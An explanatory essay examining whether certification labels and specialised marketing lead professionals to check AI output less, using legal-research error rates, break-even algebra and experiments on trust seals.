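# Do specialised and certified AI tools make people check less, and are the results worse?

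## The claim and the terms needed to test it

In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit removed a lawyer from a criminal appeal because he had drafted his briefs with a legal publisher's AI system and filed them without properly checking the citations. Companies sell specialised AI tools like this one to lawyers, radiologists, accountants and investors, often with an accuracy claim, a seal or a regulator's permission. The alternative is usually a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT or Claude, which its maker sells for any task. The question is whether people check specialised or certified tools less than other tools, and whether the errors they miss as a result outnumber the errors that the better tool avoids.

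Specialised and certified AI tools might make people check less because someone who hears that an expert has already inspected a product has less reason to inspect it again. That is often sensible, and lift passengers don't examine the cables before stepping in. The American Bar Association applies the same reasoning to legal ethics in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), which says that a tool designed for legal practice "may require less independent verification or review", particularly where the lawyer's own experience with it gives them reason to trust it. The Mississippi Bar has adopted the wording, but a contributor to the National Law Review calls it wrong. Their disagreement is mostly factual, about how good these tools are and what people do once they have one.

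### What "specialised" and "certified" can mean

Five quite different things can lie behind such words, and they differ in who answers for them.

A tool may be called specialised only because a company built it for one field. The company promises that the tool uses the right documents and vocabulary and works in a way professionals recognise. Thomson Reuters, which sells the legal research service Westlaw and the AI system CoCounsel, advertises answers grounded in its own "authoritative, proprietary content" and warns that generic AI tools "create risk faster than value". Only the vendor vouches for such a description, and it contains no figure that anyone could test.

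A vendor claim is a seller's own statement about how accurate or reliable its product is, with no outside body behind it. In May 2026 Thomson Reuters (2026) announced that it builds its CoCounsel product to a standard named "Fiduciary-Grade", after the fiduciary, a person legally bound to act in someone else's interest. The company both wrote the standard and judges whether its product meets it. In an article from the same month, Thomson Reuters (2026) describes the outputs as ready for human review and adds that AI "does not assume any additional accountability" as it takes on more professional work, so the vendor itself asks for checking. Sellers can be penalised for deceptive claims, but only after making them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle wrong answers from AI, cites the case of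 DoNotPay, which marketed its chatbot as the equal of a human lawyer without evidence. The US Federal Trade Commission imposed a penalty of $193,000.

A certificate may be stronger evidence than a vendor's own claim because it comes from an outside body, but that depends on what the body examined. The certification company MSECB (2025) certified that "the management system of Thomson Reuters" meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, and named CoCounsel within the scope. MSECB (2026) has since issued a new version that lists more products. Auditors for this standard assess an organisation in two stages and return periodically, according to *ISO 42001 explained* by DQS, another certification body. Neither certificate gives a figure for how often CoCounsel's answers are right. Thomson Reuters' announcement was headlined *CoCounsel Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023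 Certification* (2025), followed by "Another Milestone in Trusted AI". The text below mentioned the management system, but a lawyer who read only the headline could easily have thought the certificate was an assessment of the product.

Clearance is a regulator's permission to sell. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and most AI devices reach the market through a route called 510(k). According to the FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, a manufacturer using this route must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The agency reviews safety and performance data, and the average submission now runs to over 1,000 pages. High-risk devices instead need premarket approval, which requires an independent demonstration that the device is safe and effective. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates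 thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that researchers who went through the agency's public list of AI devices up to the end of 2025 found that 1,376 of 1,430 had come by the 510(k) route. Despite the word "approvals" in that title, a 510(k) decision "does not in any way denote official approval of the device" under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification* (2012), and a company that creates the opposite impression is misbranding its product. FindLaw still carried the same wording in January 2025.

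Formal verification is the odd one out, because it yields a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property on every allowed input. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, explain it with a program that invests a customer's money on the basis of a questionnaire. A tester would try the program on some number of invented customers and see whether the cautious ones got cautious portfolios; a real customer unlike any of them might still get a reckless one. To verify the program formally, an engineer writes both the neural network and the desired property as logic. The relevant part of the property is:

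For all x: RiskAverse(x) → LowRisk(f(x))

Here x is any set of answers a customer could give and f(x) is the program's recommendation, so the line means that every risk-averse customer gets a low-risk portfolio. A solver then either proves that this holds for every x or gives an example of a customer for whom it fails.

The guarantee is absolute but narrow. It does not cover whether the low-risk portfolio makes any money, and a comparable formula for "this summary of the case law is correct" is much harder to write. In principle, anyone with the skill can check the proof instead of taking someone's word for the result. But most customers lack that skill and, as Tausch and colleagues point out, the proof is as opaque to them as the AI system itself, so in practice they too are trusting a seal.

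None of the five moves responsibility away from the person who uses the output. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers over false AI-generated citations, treating the errors as failures of professional checking rather than excusable faults in a tool.

### Checking, scepticism and reliance

Checking means comparing an output with another source. Blanchard and colleagues call this "verification" and distinguish it from scepticism and reliance, which researchers often conflate with it. Scepticism is noticing that an answer may be wrong or may need a second look. Reliance is letting the answer affect what one does.

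Being sceptical, checking and avoiding an error are different things, as an invented example shows. Three lawyers get the same answer from a research tool, with a quotation from a court decision. The decision is real but the quotation is false, as happened in *Farris*. Anna finds the wording suspiciously convenient, but her deadline is an hour away, so she pastes it in without checking. Ben looks the decision up in a database and sees that it exists, but he doesn't look for the quotation in it, so he misses the error and pastes the quotation in too. Carla distrusts AI on principle and deletes the quotation without looking anything up.

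Carla checked nothing, yet her brief is the only one without false quotations. A researcher who counted false quotations in the finished briefs would put Anna and Ben in the same group and might well mistake Carla for the careful lawyer. A study of checking therefore needs to measure separately how often people check (the checking rate) and how often a check finds an error when there is one (the catch rate).

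Few studies of people working with fallible AI examine checking or scepticism. Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 such studies and classify all of them as examining reliance, six as examining checking and two as examining scepticism. They argue that promoting a tool as reliable or already vetted invites users to treat its output as checked, but they cite no experiment for this. They also call the effect of labels on scepticism an empirical question whose answer is unlikely to be uniform.

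### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists were studying people who rely too heavily on machines long before chatbots existed, mostly in aviation and later in health care. They use the term "automation bias" for using an automated aid's output as a substitute for seeking and weighing other information. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithms in hiring, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, a writer sends a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spellchecker did not underline it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice although other evidence contradicts it, such as when a driver follows satnav directions past a dead-end sign.

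AI tools can lead to both commission and omission errors. A legal research tool can lead to a commission error by citing an overruled decision, or to an omission error by leaving out the leading case. The difference matters for checking because a lawyer who looks up every citation in the answer may catch the overruled decision but will not learn about the missing case.

Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants. Parents might look in on a sleeping baby once a night instead of five times because they own a baby monitor. They are complacent if the monitor loses its signal one night in ten, but not if it almost never fails. Likewise, a finding that people check a certified AI tool less does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong, because that depends on how often the tool fails.

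The two ideas overlap. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments up to that time, treats them as different manifestations of related phenomena in which attention is central, and finds both in experts as well as novices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests that people may follow bad advice from a machine because they overlook the cues that signal an error, or because they regard the system as superior to their own judgement. A seal could plausibly strengthen that belief in the system's superiority. It has no obvious effect on how visible the cues are, and people who are short of time will overlook cues in an unlabelled tool too. According to the same report, the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so a result from a cockpit won't necessarily hold in a law office.

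### Hallucination and retrieval

The errors at issue in language tools are mostly hallucinations, meaning plausible AI output that is false or that its cited source does not support. A language model generates text in pieces, each a likely continuation of what came before, so it can produce a citation that looks plausible but isn't real. Blanchard and colleagues observe that correct and hallucinated answers can be equally fluent and sound equally confident.

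Sellers of specialised tools commonly counter this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before answering, the system searches a database, say of court decisions, and passes the documents it finds to the language model, which then answers from them. This should help, and Blanchard and colleagues accept that RAG can ground answers in reliable material if its designers build it properly. But the system can still retrieve the wrong document or misinterpret the right one. RAG may therefore change which kinds of errors remain as well as how many. A wholly invented case is easy to expose by searching for it, but if the tool misstates the holding of a real case, somebody has to read the decision to find the mistake.

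### The argument in four premises

The claim that specialised or certified tools leave people worse off is really a chain of four claims.

1. The label or the specialisation lowers checking.
2. Less checking lets more errors through.
3. The tool's errors fall less than its users believe.
4. The loss from less checking exceeds the gain from fewer errors.

Each premise can be true while the next is false. Suppose a seal persuades lawyers to stop checking whether cited cases exist, but the tool only ever cites real ones. Premise 1 is then true and premise 2 is false, because the abandoned checks were not catching any errors. Or suppose less checking does let errors through, but users know exactly how good the tool is. Premise 3 is then false, because they have knowingly accepted some errors to save time, though their clients may object.

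The step to premise 4 does not always hold, though it is the one people most easily take for granted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a general-purpose tool gets 20 answers in 100 wrong and its users catch half of the errors, so 10 remain. A specialised tool gets 5 wrong, but its users believe it gets only 1 wrong and check nothing, so all 5 remain. They end up with half as many errors even though they overrated their tool and stopped checking. If the specialised tool had got 12 wrong, the same behaviour would have left 12 errors, more than with the general-purpose tool. The result depends on how many errors the tool makes, how often people check, and how often a check succeeds.

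Testing a tool on its own does not measure those quantities, even if it scores well. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios, some with the help of language models. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they normally would. This result is not evidence for premise 4, because the models were general-purpose and the problems arose from the whole interaction between person and model, not specifically from a lack of checking. But it does show that premise 4 can't be settled by testing a tool without its users.

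## When a better tool gives worse results

A specialised tool that makes fewer errors can still leave more errors in the finished work if people check its output less. Simple algebra shows when this can happen, and the risk is greatest for people who used to check the most.

### The residual error rate

Take 100 answers from a tool that gets 20 of them wrong, and a user who checks every second answer and finds four errors in five when she looks. She checks 10 of the 20 wrong answers and finds 8 of the errors, so 12 get past her. In symbols, e is the tool's error rate (here 0.2), c is the checking rate (0.5) and d is the catch rate (0.8). She finds any given error with probability cd and misses it with probability 1 − cd. The residual error rate, meaning the share of all answers that are wrong and get past her, is therefore:

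r = e(1 − cd)

Here that is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) uses the same formula for workers who correct an AI system's output, with a single term in place of cd.

The formula assumes that she is as likely to check a right answer as a wrong one. If she can sense which answers are doubtful, her 50 checks might cover 15 of the 20 errors instead of 10, and only 8 would get past her. This is one reason to value a tool whose weak spots are predictable. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, recommends such tools because people can focus their checks on the tasks where the AI is likely to fail.

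### When the better tool can lose

Write e0, c0 and d0 for the general-purpose tool and its users, and e1, c1 and d1 for the specialised one. The specialised tool leaves more errors if

e1(1 − c1d1) > e0(1 − c0d0)

The worst case for the specialised tool is that nobody checks it at all. Then c1 is zero, every error gets through, and the left side is simply e1. So the specialised tool can do worse only if e1 > e0(1 − c0d0). Dividing by e0 and rearranging gives the break-even condition:

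c0d0 > 1 − e1/e0

The left side is the share of the old tool's errors that users were catching, and the right side is the share of errors that the new tool avoids. Switching can do harm only if users were catching a larger share than the new tool avoids.

People who hardly checked before have little to lose by checking less. Someone who caught one error in ten and switches to a tool that makes half as many will end up with fewer errors, even if he stops checking altogether. A colleague who caught nine in ten could end up with far more after the same switch if she trusts the new tool and checks less carefully.

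### An example from legal research

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports tests from spring 2024 in which GPT-4, a general-purpose model, hallucinated on 43% of legal questions, and two specialised research tools on 17% and 33%. The researchers chose hard questions, so these aren't everyday rates, and the products have changed since. The figures here only illustrate how the formula behaves.

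Suppose, using invented numbers, that lawyers check 80% of the general model's answers and that a check finds 90% of errors. They catch 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the errors, which leaves an error rate of 0.43 × 0.28 = 12.0%. The tool with a 17% error rate makes 60% fewer errors than the general model, and the tool with a 33% error rate makes 23% fewer. Both reductions are smaller than the 72% achieved by checking, so either tool could leave the lawyers worse off if they stopped checking.

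How far would checking have to fall? Setting each specialised tool's residual rate equal to 12.0% gives:

0.17(1 − 0.9c) = 0.120, so c = 0.32

0.33(1 − 0.9c) = 0.120, so c = 0.71

With the 17% tool, the lawyers still get better results as long as they check at least 32% of the answers, so they can drop more than half of their checks. With the 33% tool, they get worse results if they check less than 71%, which means dropping only about one check in nine.

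The margin shrinks as general-purpose tools catch up. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* reports a July 2025 test in which ChatGPT with web search scored 80% for accuracy and the legal tools scored 78% to 81%. The best legal tool gave 19 wrong answers in 100 against ChatGPT's 20, so it would lose its lead if checking fell from 80% to below 78%. When two tools are that close, a label that reduces checking even slightly matters more than the difference in quality.

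### Why a sensible user checks less

Nobody needs to be lazy for checking to fall. A check costs time and is worth making only if the errors it is likely to find would cost more. For a user who wants to keep total costs down, checking pays if

believed error rate × catch rate × loss from an error > cost of a check

Suppose a check takes $25 of a lawyer's time, an error that gets through costs $500, and a check finds 90% of errors. The lawyer would then expect checking to save money if they believe the tool's error rate is above 25 ÷ (0.9 × 500), or about 5.6%.

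Now a vendor tells the lawyer that its tool is wrong 1% of the time. A check would save her 0.01 × 0.9 × $500 = $4.50 on average and cost $25, so she skips it. That's the right decision on the information she has. But if the true rate is 17%, each unchecked answer costs 0.17 × $500 = $85 on average. Had she stayed with the general model and checked every answer, she would have paid $25 for the check plus 0.43 × 0.1 × $500 = $21.50 for the errors she missed, or $46.50 in all. The same sums for each error rate give the expected cost of an answer:

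| True error rate | Never checked | Always checked |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | $215.00 | $46.50 |
| 33% | $165.00 | $41.50 |
| 17% | $85.00 | $33.50 |
| 1% | $5.00 | $25.50 |

The 17% tool is better than the general model, and a lawyer who knew its true error rate would check its answers and save $13 on each. Believing the false figure instead costs her $51.50 an answer, about four times that saving.

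This calculation treats a check as all or nothing, but a reader can look for two minutes or twenty. Lijo (2026) models that choice in *Counting the Bandages*. In his model, the chance that an error remains undiscovered falls steadily as the reader keeps looking, and a sensible reader stops when another minute of checking would save less than a minute on average. The error rate at which they stop depends on how much time a missed error would lose and how long errors take to find, not on how bad the draft was at first. A worse draft just takes longer to bring down to that rate. So for a reader who knows the true error rate, a better tool saves time but leaves the final error rate unchanged, until the tool is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, and missing it loses ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile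 until the error rate falls to about 0.85%.

A reader who thinks the tool is better than it is will be, in Lijo's phrase, "faster and worse". In the same example, if she believes the error rate is a tenth of the true one, and the true one is well above the threshold, she saves about 12 minutes on each task. But once the effects of the extra errors are counted, she or somebody else has lost 33.5 minutes. If she instead believes the tool is ten times worse than it is, she wastes only about 7 minutes.

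Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer, so his result is not direct evidence about people. A language model checked short financial briefs against company filings, with instructions that set a penalty for each look-up and each missed error. Lijo planted a wrong figure in 30% of the briefs. When he gave the reviewer the true rate, it checked all 40 briefs and caught every wrong figure. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of the 40, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. It corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so the false rate reduced how much it checked but not how well. Telling the reviewer to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped, because in most of those runs its output mentioned the caveat but it still checked nothing.

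### When someone else bears the loss

So far we have assumed that users bear the harm from their own mistakes. In practice, much of it falls on a lawyer's client or a doctor's patient, so the lawyer or doctor can cut back too far on checking even if everyone knows exactly how good the tool is.

Suppose the lawyer bears only $100 of the $500 loss, in embarrassment or a reduced fee, and the client bears the rest. Checking is then worthwhile for her only if the error rate is above 25 ÷ (0.9 × 100), or about 28%. She therefore checks the general model's answers, 43% of which are wrong, but not the specialised tool's, 17% of which are wrong. When she switches to the specialised tool, the share of answers that are wrong and get past her rises from 4.3% to 17%. Her client gets about four times as many errors from the better tool, even though she has believed no false claim and has acted correctly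 in her own interest.

Economists use the term moral hazard for people taking less care when someone else bears part of the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this with workers who decide whether to hand a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result, and an employer who faces different losses from theirs. In the model, the value of the work to the employer can fall even when the AI raises the basic success rate and the workers have no psychological bias. A small difference in how well workers can check the output can also determine whether they check it or pass it straight on. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) similarly shows that the loss from people's reduced effort can outweigh what an unreliable assistant contributes.

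Liability law can change how accurate a tool must be before people stop checking it. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model an expert who gets a recommendation from an AI system and can check it before taking a risk with a client. She checks only if the system's accuracy is middling. If accuracy is poor, she avoids the risk whatever the system recommends, and if it is high, she follows the recommendation unchecked. When she is liable for the harm, she checks whenever checking is worthwhile for society as a whole. When the developer is liable, she may check too little, though the developer then has a reason to make the system more accurate. They also find that improving the underlying technology can backfire, because the expert may stop making checks that are still worthwhile.

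An employer might try to encourage checking with bonuses, but this gets more expensive as the tool improves. With the numbers above, a bonus for each correct answer would have to be about $65 to make checking worthwhile for the model with a 43% error rate, and $163 for the tool with a 17% error rate. At an error rate of 1%, it would be almost $2,800 an answer, because nearly every answer earns the bonus without a check. Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme that pays only for accuracy, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as errors become rarer. They propose planting errors and rewarding people for finding them. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Bastani and Cachon conclude from the same problem that a rational firm might prefer a less reliable tool because it keeps people engaged.

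These results are all theoretical. They show that the harm from checking less can outweigh the benefit of a better tool, even when everyone acts rationally, but experiments are needed to show how often this happens.

### Errors that are harder to spot

The examples above used the same catch rate for both tools. That probably makes the specialised tool's results look better than they would be, because better tools tend to remove the errors that were easiest to catch.

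*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the rules on AI in New York's courts, separates how often a tool fails from how severe the failure is and how likely someone is to catch it. Invented cases, which a single search exposes, are much easier to catch than real cases that the tool has misdescribed. Magesh and colleagues describe a legal tool that cited a real Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what it held. Omissions are harder still to catch because, Williams argues, the only way to find a missing precedent is to redo the research.

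Suppose that the general model's 43 errors per 100 answers consist of 26 invented cases and 17 misdescribed ones, and that a check catches 95% of the inventions but only half of the misdescriptions. These numbers are also hypothetical. If lawyers check every answer, they miss 1.3 inventions and 8.5 misdescriptions, or 9.8 errors in total. With a specialised tool that never invents a case but misdescribes just as many, they miss 8.5. The tool avoids 26 errors, but the lawyers would have caught nearly 25 of those anyway. They would have to check at least 85% of the specialised tool's answers to miss fewer errors than they would by checking all of the general model's.

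Errors may also become harder to catch because they are rare. Psychologists have found that in visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage scans, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite experiments in which the share missed rose from 10% to between 30% and 40% when targets were made rarer and nothing else changed. Trained searchers such as radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies the finding to AI and concludes that very accurate output can become more burdensome to check as it improves.

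If something similar happened with the legal tools, the earlier comparison would change a good deal. Suppose the catch rate stays at 90% for the general model but falls to 60% for the specialised ones. To match the general model, users of the 17% tool would then have to check 49% of its answers instead of 32%. The 33% tool couldn't match it, because even if lawyers checked every answer, they would miss errors in 13.2% of them (0.33 × 0.4).

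The effect may not carry over in full, because reading a court decision is not much like scanning a suitcase. In several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, the effect appeared only when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, and lawyers rarely find out so quickly. An error rate of 17% also isn't especially low, so the concern is greater for tools that fail once in a few hundred answers.

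### Harm, time and other readers

The residual error rate gives every error the same weight. If the specialised tool's errors cost $250 each on average instead of $500, using it unchecked costs $42.50 an answer, slightly less than the $46.50 for the general model with full checking. If they cost $1,000 each, using it unchecked costs $170 an answer. A comparison based on error counts can therefore make the specialised tool look worse or better than it is.

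It also ignores the time that people save. Moving from the general model with full checking to the 17% tool with no checking saves $25 an answer and lets through 12.7 more errors per 100. Dividing the saving by the extra errors per answer, as Lijo suggests, gives a break-even cost of about $197 per missed error. If a missed error costs less than that, the lawyer is better off not checking. That may well be the case for a first look at an unfamiliar topic, but it's hard to believe for a brief filed in court.

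Finally, the user is seldom the last reader. If a colleague or the opposing lawyer catches half of the errors the user misses, both tools' remaining error rates halve and their order stays the same. The order can change if later readers are better at catching one tool's errors than the other's, or if the colleague relaxes because of the same label. Opponents are also a poor safeguard, because by the time they find an error it has already embarrassed someone. Williams cites a database of more than 2,293 incidents of AI hallucination in legal filings. It contains only errors that somebody noticed, so it probably holds far more invented cases than misdescribed ones, which are harder to notice.

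### Checking less as the purpose of a better tool

A vendor could fairly reply that customers are paying to check less. If the tool really is wrong 1% of the time, a lawyer who always checks it spends $25.50 an answer, compared with $5 for one who never does, so requiring the check would remove most of the tool's value.

The reply is right about some reductions in checking. A reduction is justified when the dropped checks would have cost more than they saved, given the tool's true error rate and everyone's losses. It is unjustified when the checks were still worth making and people dropped them because they misjudged the error rate or because someone else bore the losses. The lawyer who skips the check on a tool with a claimed 1% error rate is acting sensibly if the claim is true, but loses $51.50 per answer if the true rate is 17%.

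Checking less can let more errors through even when it is justified. If a specialised tool is wrong 5% of the time, just under the 5.6% threshold, the lawyer is right not to check, and 5% of her answers will be wrong, compared with 4.3% when she used the general model and checked everything. But each answer now costs her $25 instead of $46.50. A study that counted only errors would miss this saving and record the switch as a failure.

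In practice, it is hard to know which situation one is in. The American Bar Association's opinion allows lawyers to check less where experience gives them reason to trust a tool, but experience counts as evidence only if they checked the answers at the time. By the standard statistical rule that Lijo uses, 53 answers in a row without an error show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5.6%, provided the checks missed nothing. His threshold of 0.85% requires 352. A lawyer who has used a tool for a year without checking its answers has no such record, even if nobody has complained.

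A tool's clean record is also evidence only about the kind of work it was used for. Williams gives the example of a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and then asks it to draft arguments from a large set of long ones. Vendors also keep changing the models their tools run on. He concludes that a lawyer who can't test the tool on the task in hand has no basis for checking less, and must either check everything or accept a significant risk. Checking everything can use up most of the time the tool was supposed to save.

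## Whether labels such as "certified" or "specialist" change behaviour

A researcher could test whether a label makes people check less by giving two groups the same AI answers with the same planted errors, telling only one group that the tool is certified, and logging what everyone looks up. Most experiments on labels instead describe an imaginary tool and ask people how much they trust it or whether they would use it. Their results are relevant to premise 1 only if people who trust a tool more also check it less, which needs separate evidence.

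Some people describe a certification label as a substitute for checking an AI system themselves. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 members of the public in Switzerland for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023). One, who was not an expert, said a label "gives me proof" that experts had tested the system. Others feared that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

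### Seals and trust

Scharowski and colleagues then surveyed 302 Swiss residents whose ages and genders matched the census. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as screening job applicants, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust each system and how willing they would be to use it. Then they read about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss seal, and rated the same systems again as if they had earned it. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes systems and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. When asked directly, 71% said they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if it had a label.

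De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, compared people who saw a seal for "trustworthy AI" with others who saw none. In their first two experiments, people imagined applying to a company where an AI system called MyJob decides whom to interview. The seal came with an explanation of what it meant, and the second experiment added a more detailed seal that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. The third used a larger British sample and included low-stakes systems that recommend music and television series. In all three experiments, the seals raised people's trust in the system and their intention to use it. In the first and third, the seal had no significant further effect on intention once the researchers allowed for trust, so they describe adoption as working "through" trust.

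Tausch and colleagues found that labelling a financial program as certified or verified made almost no difference to how much people trusted it or let it invest. They asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an adviser should invest. One group had a human adviser, and the other three had a program called FinBot. FinBot had no assurance in one group, a certificate from TÜV, a German inspection body, in another, and a formal verification that it respected customers' preferences in the third. Average trust was 3.16 out of 5 without any assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the verification. The average investments were €51,673 without any assurance, €54,454 with the certificate and €56,020 with the verification. Differences of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.54).

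The median investment was €65,000 for the verified program and €50,000 for the other two. Tausch and colleagues take this as a hint that verification affects behaviour even when it doesn't affect reported trust. But people favoured round sums such as €50,000 and €80,000, so the median could move a long way if only a few people chose differently. A test based on ranks found no significant difference. The sums also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about €31,000, so the true effect of verification on the average investment could plausibly be anything from €3,000 less to €12,000 more.

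The studies used different scales, so the table gives each change as a percentage of the scale's full length. For MyJob and its sister systems, trust means belief in the system's competence. For FinBot, use means the share of the €100,000 invested.

| Study | Label | People in the comparison | Change in trust | Change in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues, high stakes | Digital Trust Label | 302 | +9.1 | +8.4 |
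| Scharowski and colleagues, low stakes | Digital Trust Label | 302 | +6.6 | +4.6 |
| De Almeida and colleagues, first experiment | Simple seal | 128 | +15.8 | +18.3 |
| De Almeida and colleagues, second experiment | Simple seal | 232 (three groups) | +34.3 | +36.8 |
| De Almeida and colleagues, second experiment | Detailed seal | 232 (three groups) | +43.8 | +41.0 |
| De Almeida and colleagues, third experiment, low stakes | Detailed seal | 846 (both levels of stakes) | +12.8 | +9.2 |
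| Tausch and colleagues | Certificate | 392 (three groups) | −2.5 | +2.8 |
| Tausch and colleagues | Formal verification | 392 (three groups) | −3.0 | +4.3 |

None of the participants checked anything, and the use column records only what they said they would do or, for FinBot, how they would divide a hypothetical sum of money.

### Why the results differ

The effect sizes in the table are hard to take literally. The same simple seal had about twice the effect in the second MyJob experiment as in the first, and the two confidence intervals don't overlap. Both experiments used the same imaginary company, and the researchers recruited both samples through social media and direct messages, so it isn't clear what else differed.

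The studies probably disagree partly because they compared labels with different things. Scharowski and colleagues surveyed the same people before and after introducing the label, so participants could easily guess what the survey was about. No group gave two ratings without seeing a label, so the study could not show how much ratings rise just from asking again. In their third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues described each unlabelled system as not having received a certification label. This made the comparison cleaner in one respect, because everyone knew that such labels existed. But sellers rarely disclose that a product lacks a certificate, so the experiment probably overstates the difference a buyer would notice.

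Tausch and colleagues, by contrast, added warnings to their labels. They described FinBot as certified but warned that the certificate did not ensure that the program functioned correctly. For the verified version, they warned that verification did not ensure appropriate working processes. Both warnings are accurate, but few vendors would print them so prominently. The null result may therefore apply to labels with such prominent warnings but not to the labels used in press releases.

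The issuer of the seal also matters. *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online study in which seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, but did raise it among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. The Swiss interviewees also wanted an independent issuer with no financial ties to the company. This evidence suggests that a vendor's own standard, such as Thomson Reuters' "Fiduciary-Grade", should be less persuasive than a certificate, but none of these experiments compared the two.

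Another explanation for null results is the "trust tipping point", which Tausch and colleagues take from research by Adam and colleagues on website seals. In this theory, a seal raises people's trust in something they have doubts about, but adds nothing once their trust has passed a certain level.

The Swiss results fit this loosely, since the label added more trust where there was less to begin with. But the explanation doesn't work well for FinBot. Trust in the version without assurance averaged 3.16 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 54 on a scale from 0 to 100. The Swiss participants started from 67 for the low-stakes systems, and the label still raised their trust. The questionnaires differed, so the comparison is rough, but trust in FinBot had plenty of room to rise and didn't. De Almeida and colleagues also found that the seal's effect didn't differ significantly between high and low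 stakes. Unless researchers can say in advance where the tipping point lies, they can use it to explain away any null result.

If there is a tipping point, though, seals would mainly affect people who distrust a tool, and those are probably the people who check it most. Under the break-even condition, they also have the most to lose from checking less.

Finally, people may respond to a seal without knowing what it covers. Tausch and colleagues cite Houston and Taylor's study of WebTrust, an early seal for online shops. The seal certified a shop's business and security practices, but shoppers took it as a sign that the products were good. People could misread the Digital Trust Label in a similar way. Its 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability (such as keeping the service running) and fair treatment of users. Interviewees pointed out that the label did not cover the AI's accuracy,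 but most survey participants said that a label would make them more likely to accept the AI's decisions.

Even formal verification, the most exact of these assurances, seems to work partly through the impression it gives. Wischnewski and colleagues found that people most wanted verification seals, although they understood them least. Participants who saw the verified FinBot also felt they had a clearer idea of how it worked and what its limits were (3.30 out of 5, against 2.95 with no assurance), although the researchers had not explained verification in detail.

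### From more trust to less checking

Even a reliable rise in trust could leave checking unchanged. The lawyer in the earlier example checks whenever she believes that more than about 5.6% of a tool's answers are wrong. If a certificate lowers her estimate from 20% to 10%, she trusts the tool more but still checks every answer. If it lowers her estimate from 6% to 5%, she stops checking, though the change would hardly show on a trust questionnaire. An average rise of nine points on a trust scale therefore can't be converted into a fall in the checking rate, because that fall depends on how many users' error estimates drop below their own thresholds.

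The amount people invest is closer to real behaviour than a trust rating is, but neither measures checking. A customer could give FinBot €80,000 and still read every statement. Trust also explained only about 24% of the variation in how much people invested, so people who reported the same trust often invested quite different amounts.

In a review, Blanchard and colleagues cite a survey by Lee and colleagues in which knowledge workers who had more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. But this is a correlation between self-reports, and thinking less critically might make people more confident. The same review describes an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which an intervention made people trust AI less as a source of information, but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims that an AI had generated. Presumably, trust can also rise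 without changing what people do with an answer.

The experiment that comes closest to testing premise 1 had 644 people use an AI system that identifies bacterial infestations. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, an AI company's summary of the research paper of the same name, reports results from before and after they used the system. Beforehand, people who heard that it was certified trusted it more (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). This fits premise 1, though vigilance was only about 5% lower. Nobody had seen any output yet, so the vigilance score can only reflect how watchful people expected to be.

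Both effects faded once people had used the system, and their trust and vigilance then depended mainly on how reliable it had been. Experience also mattered more than labels for FinBot. Tausch and colleagues told half of their participants that the adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust differed between the two groups by 1.25 standard deviations, a very large effect, even though participants were also told that the returns were partly due to market conditions.

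A label may therefore affect beginners most, provided they later learn how well the tool performs. Lawyers who stop checking its output may never learn this, so a certificate could have a lasting effect on them.

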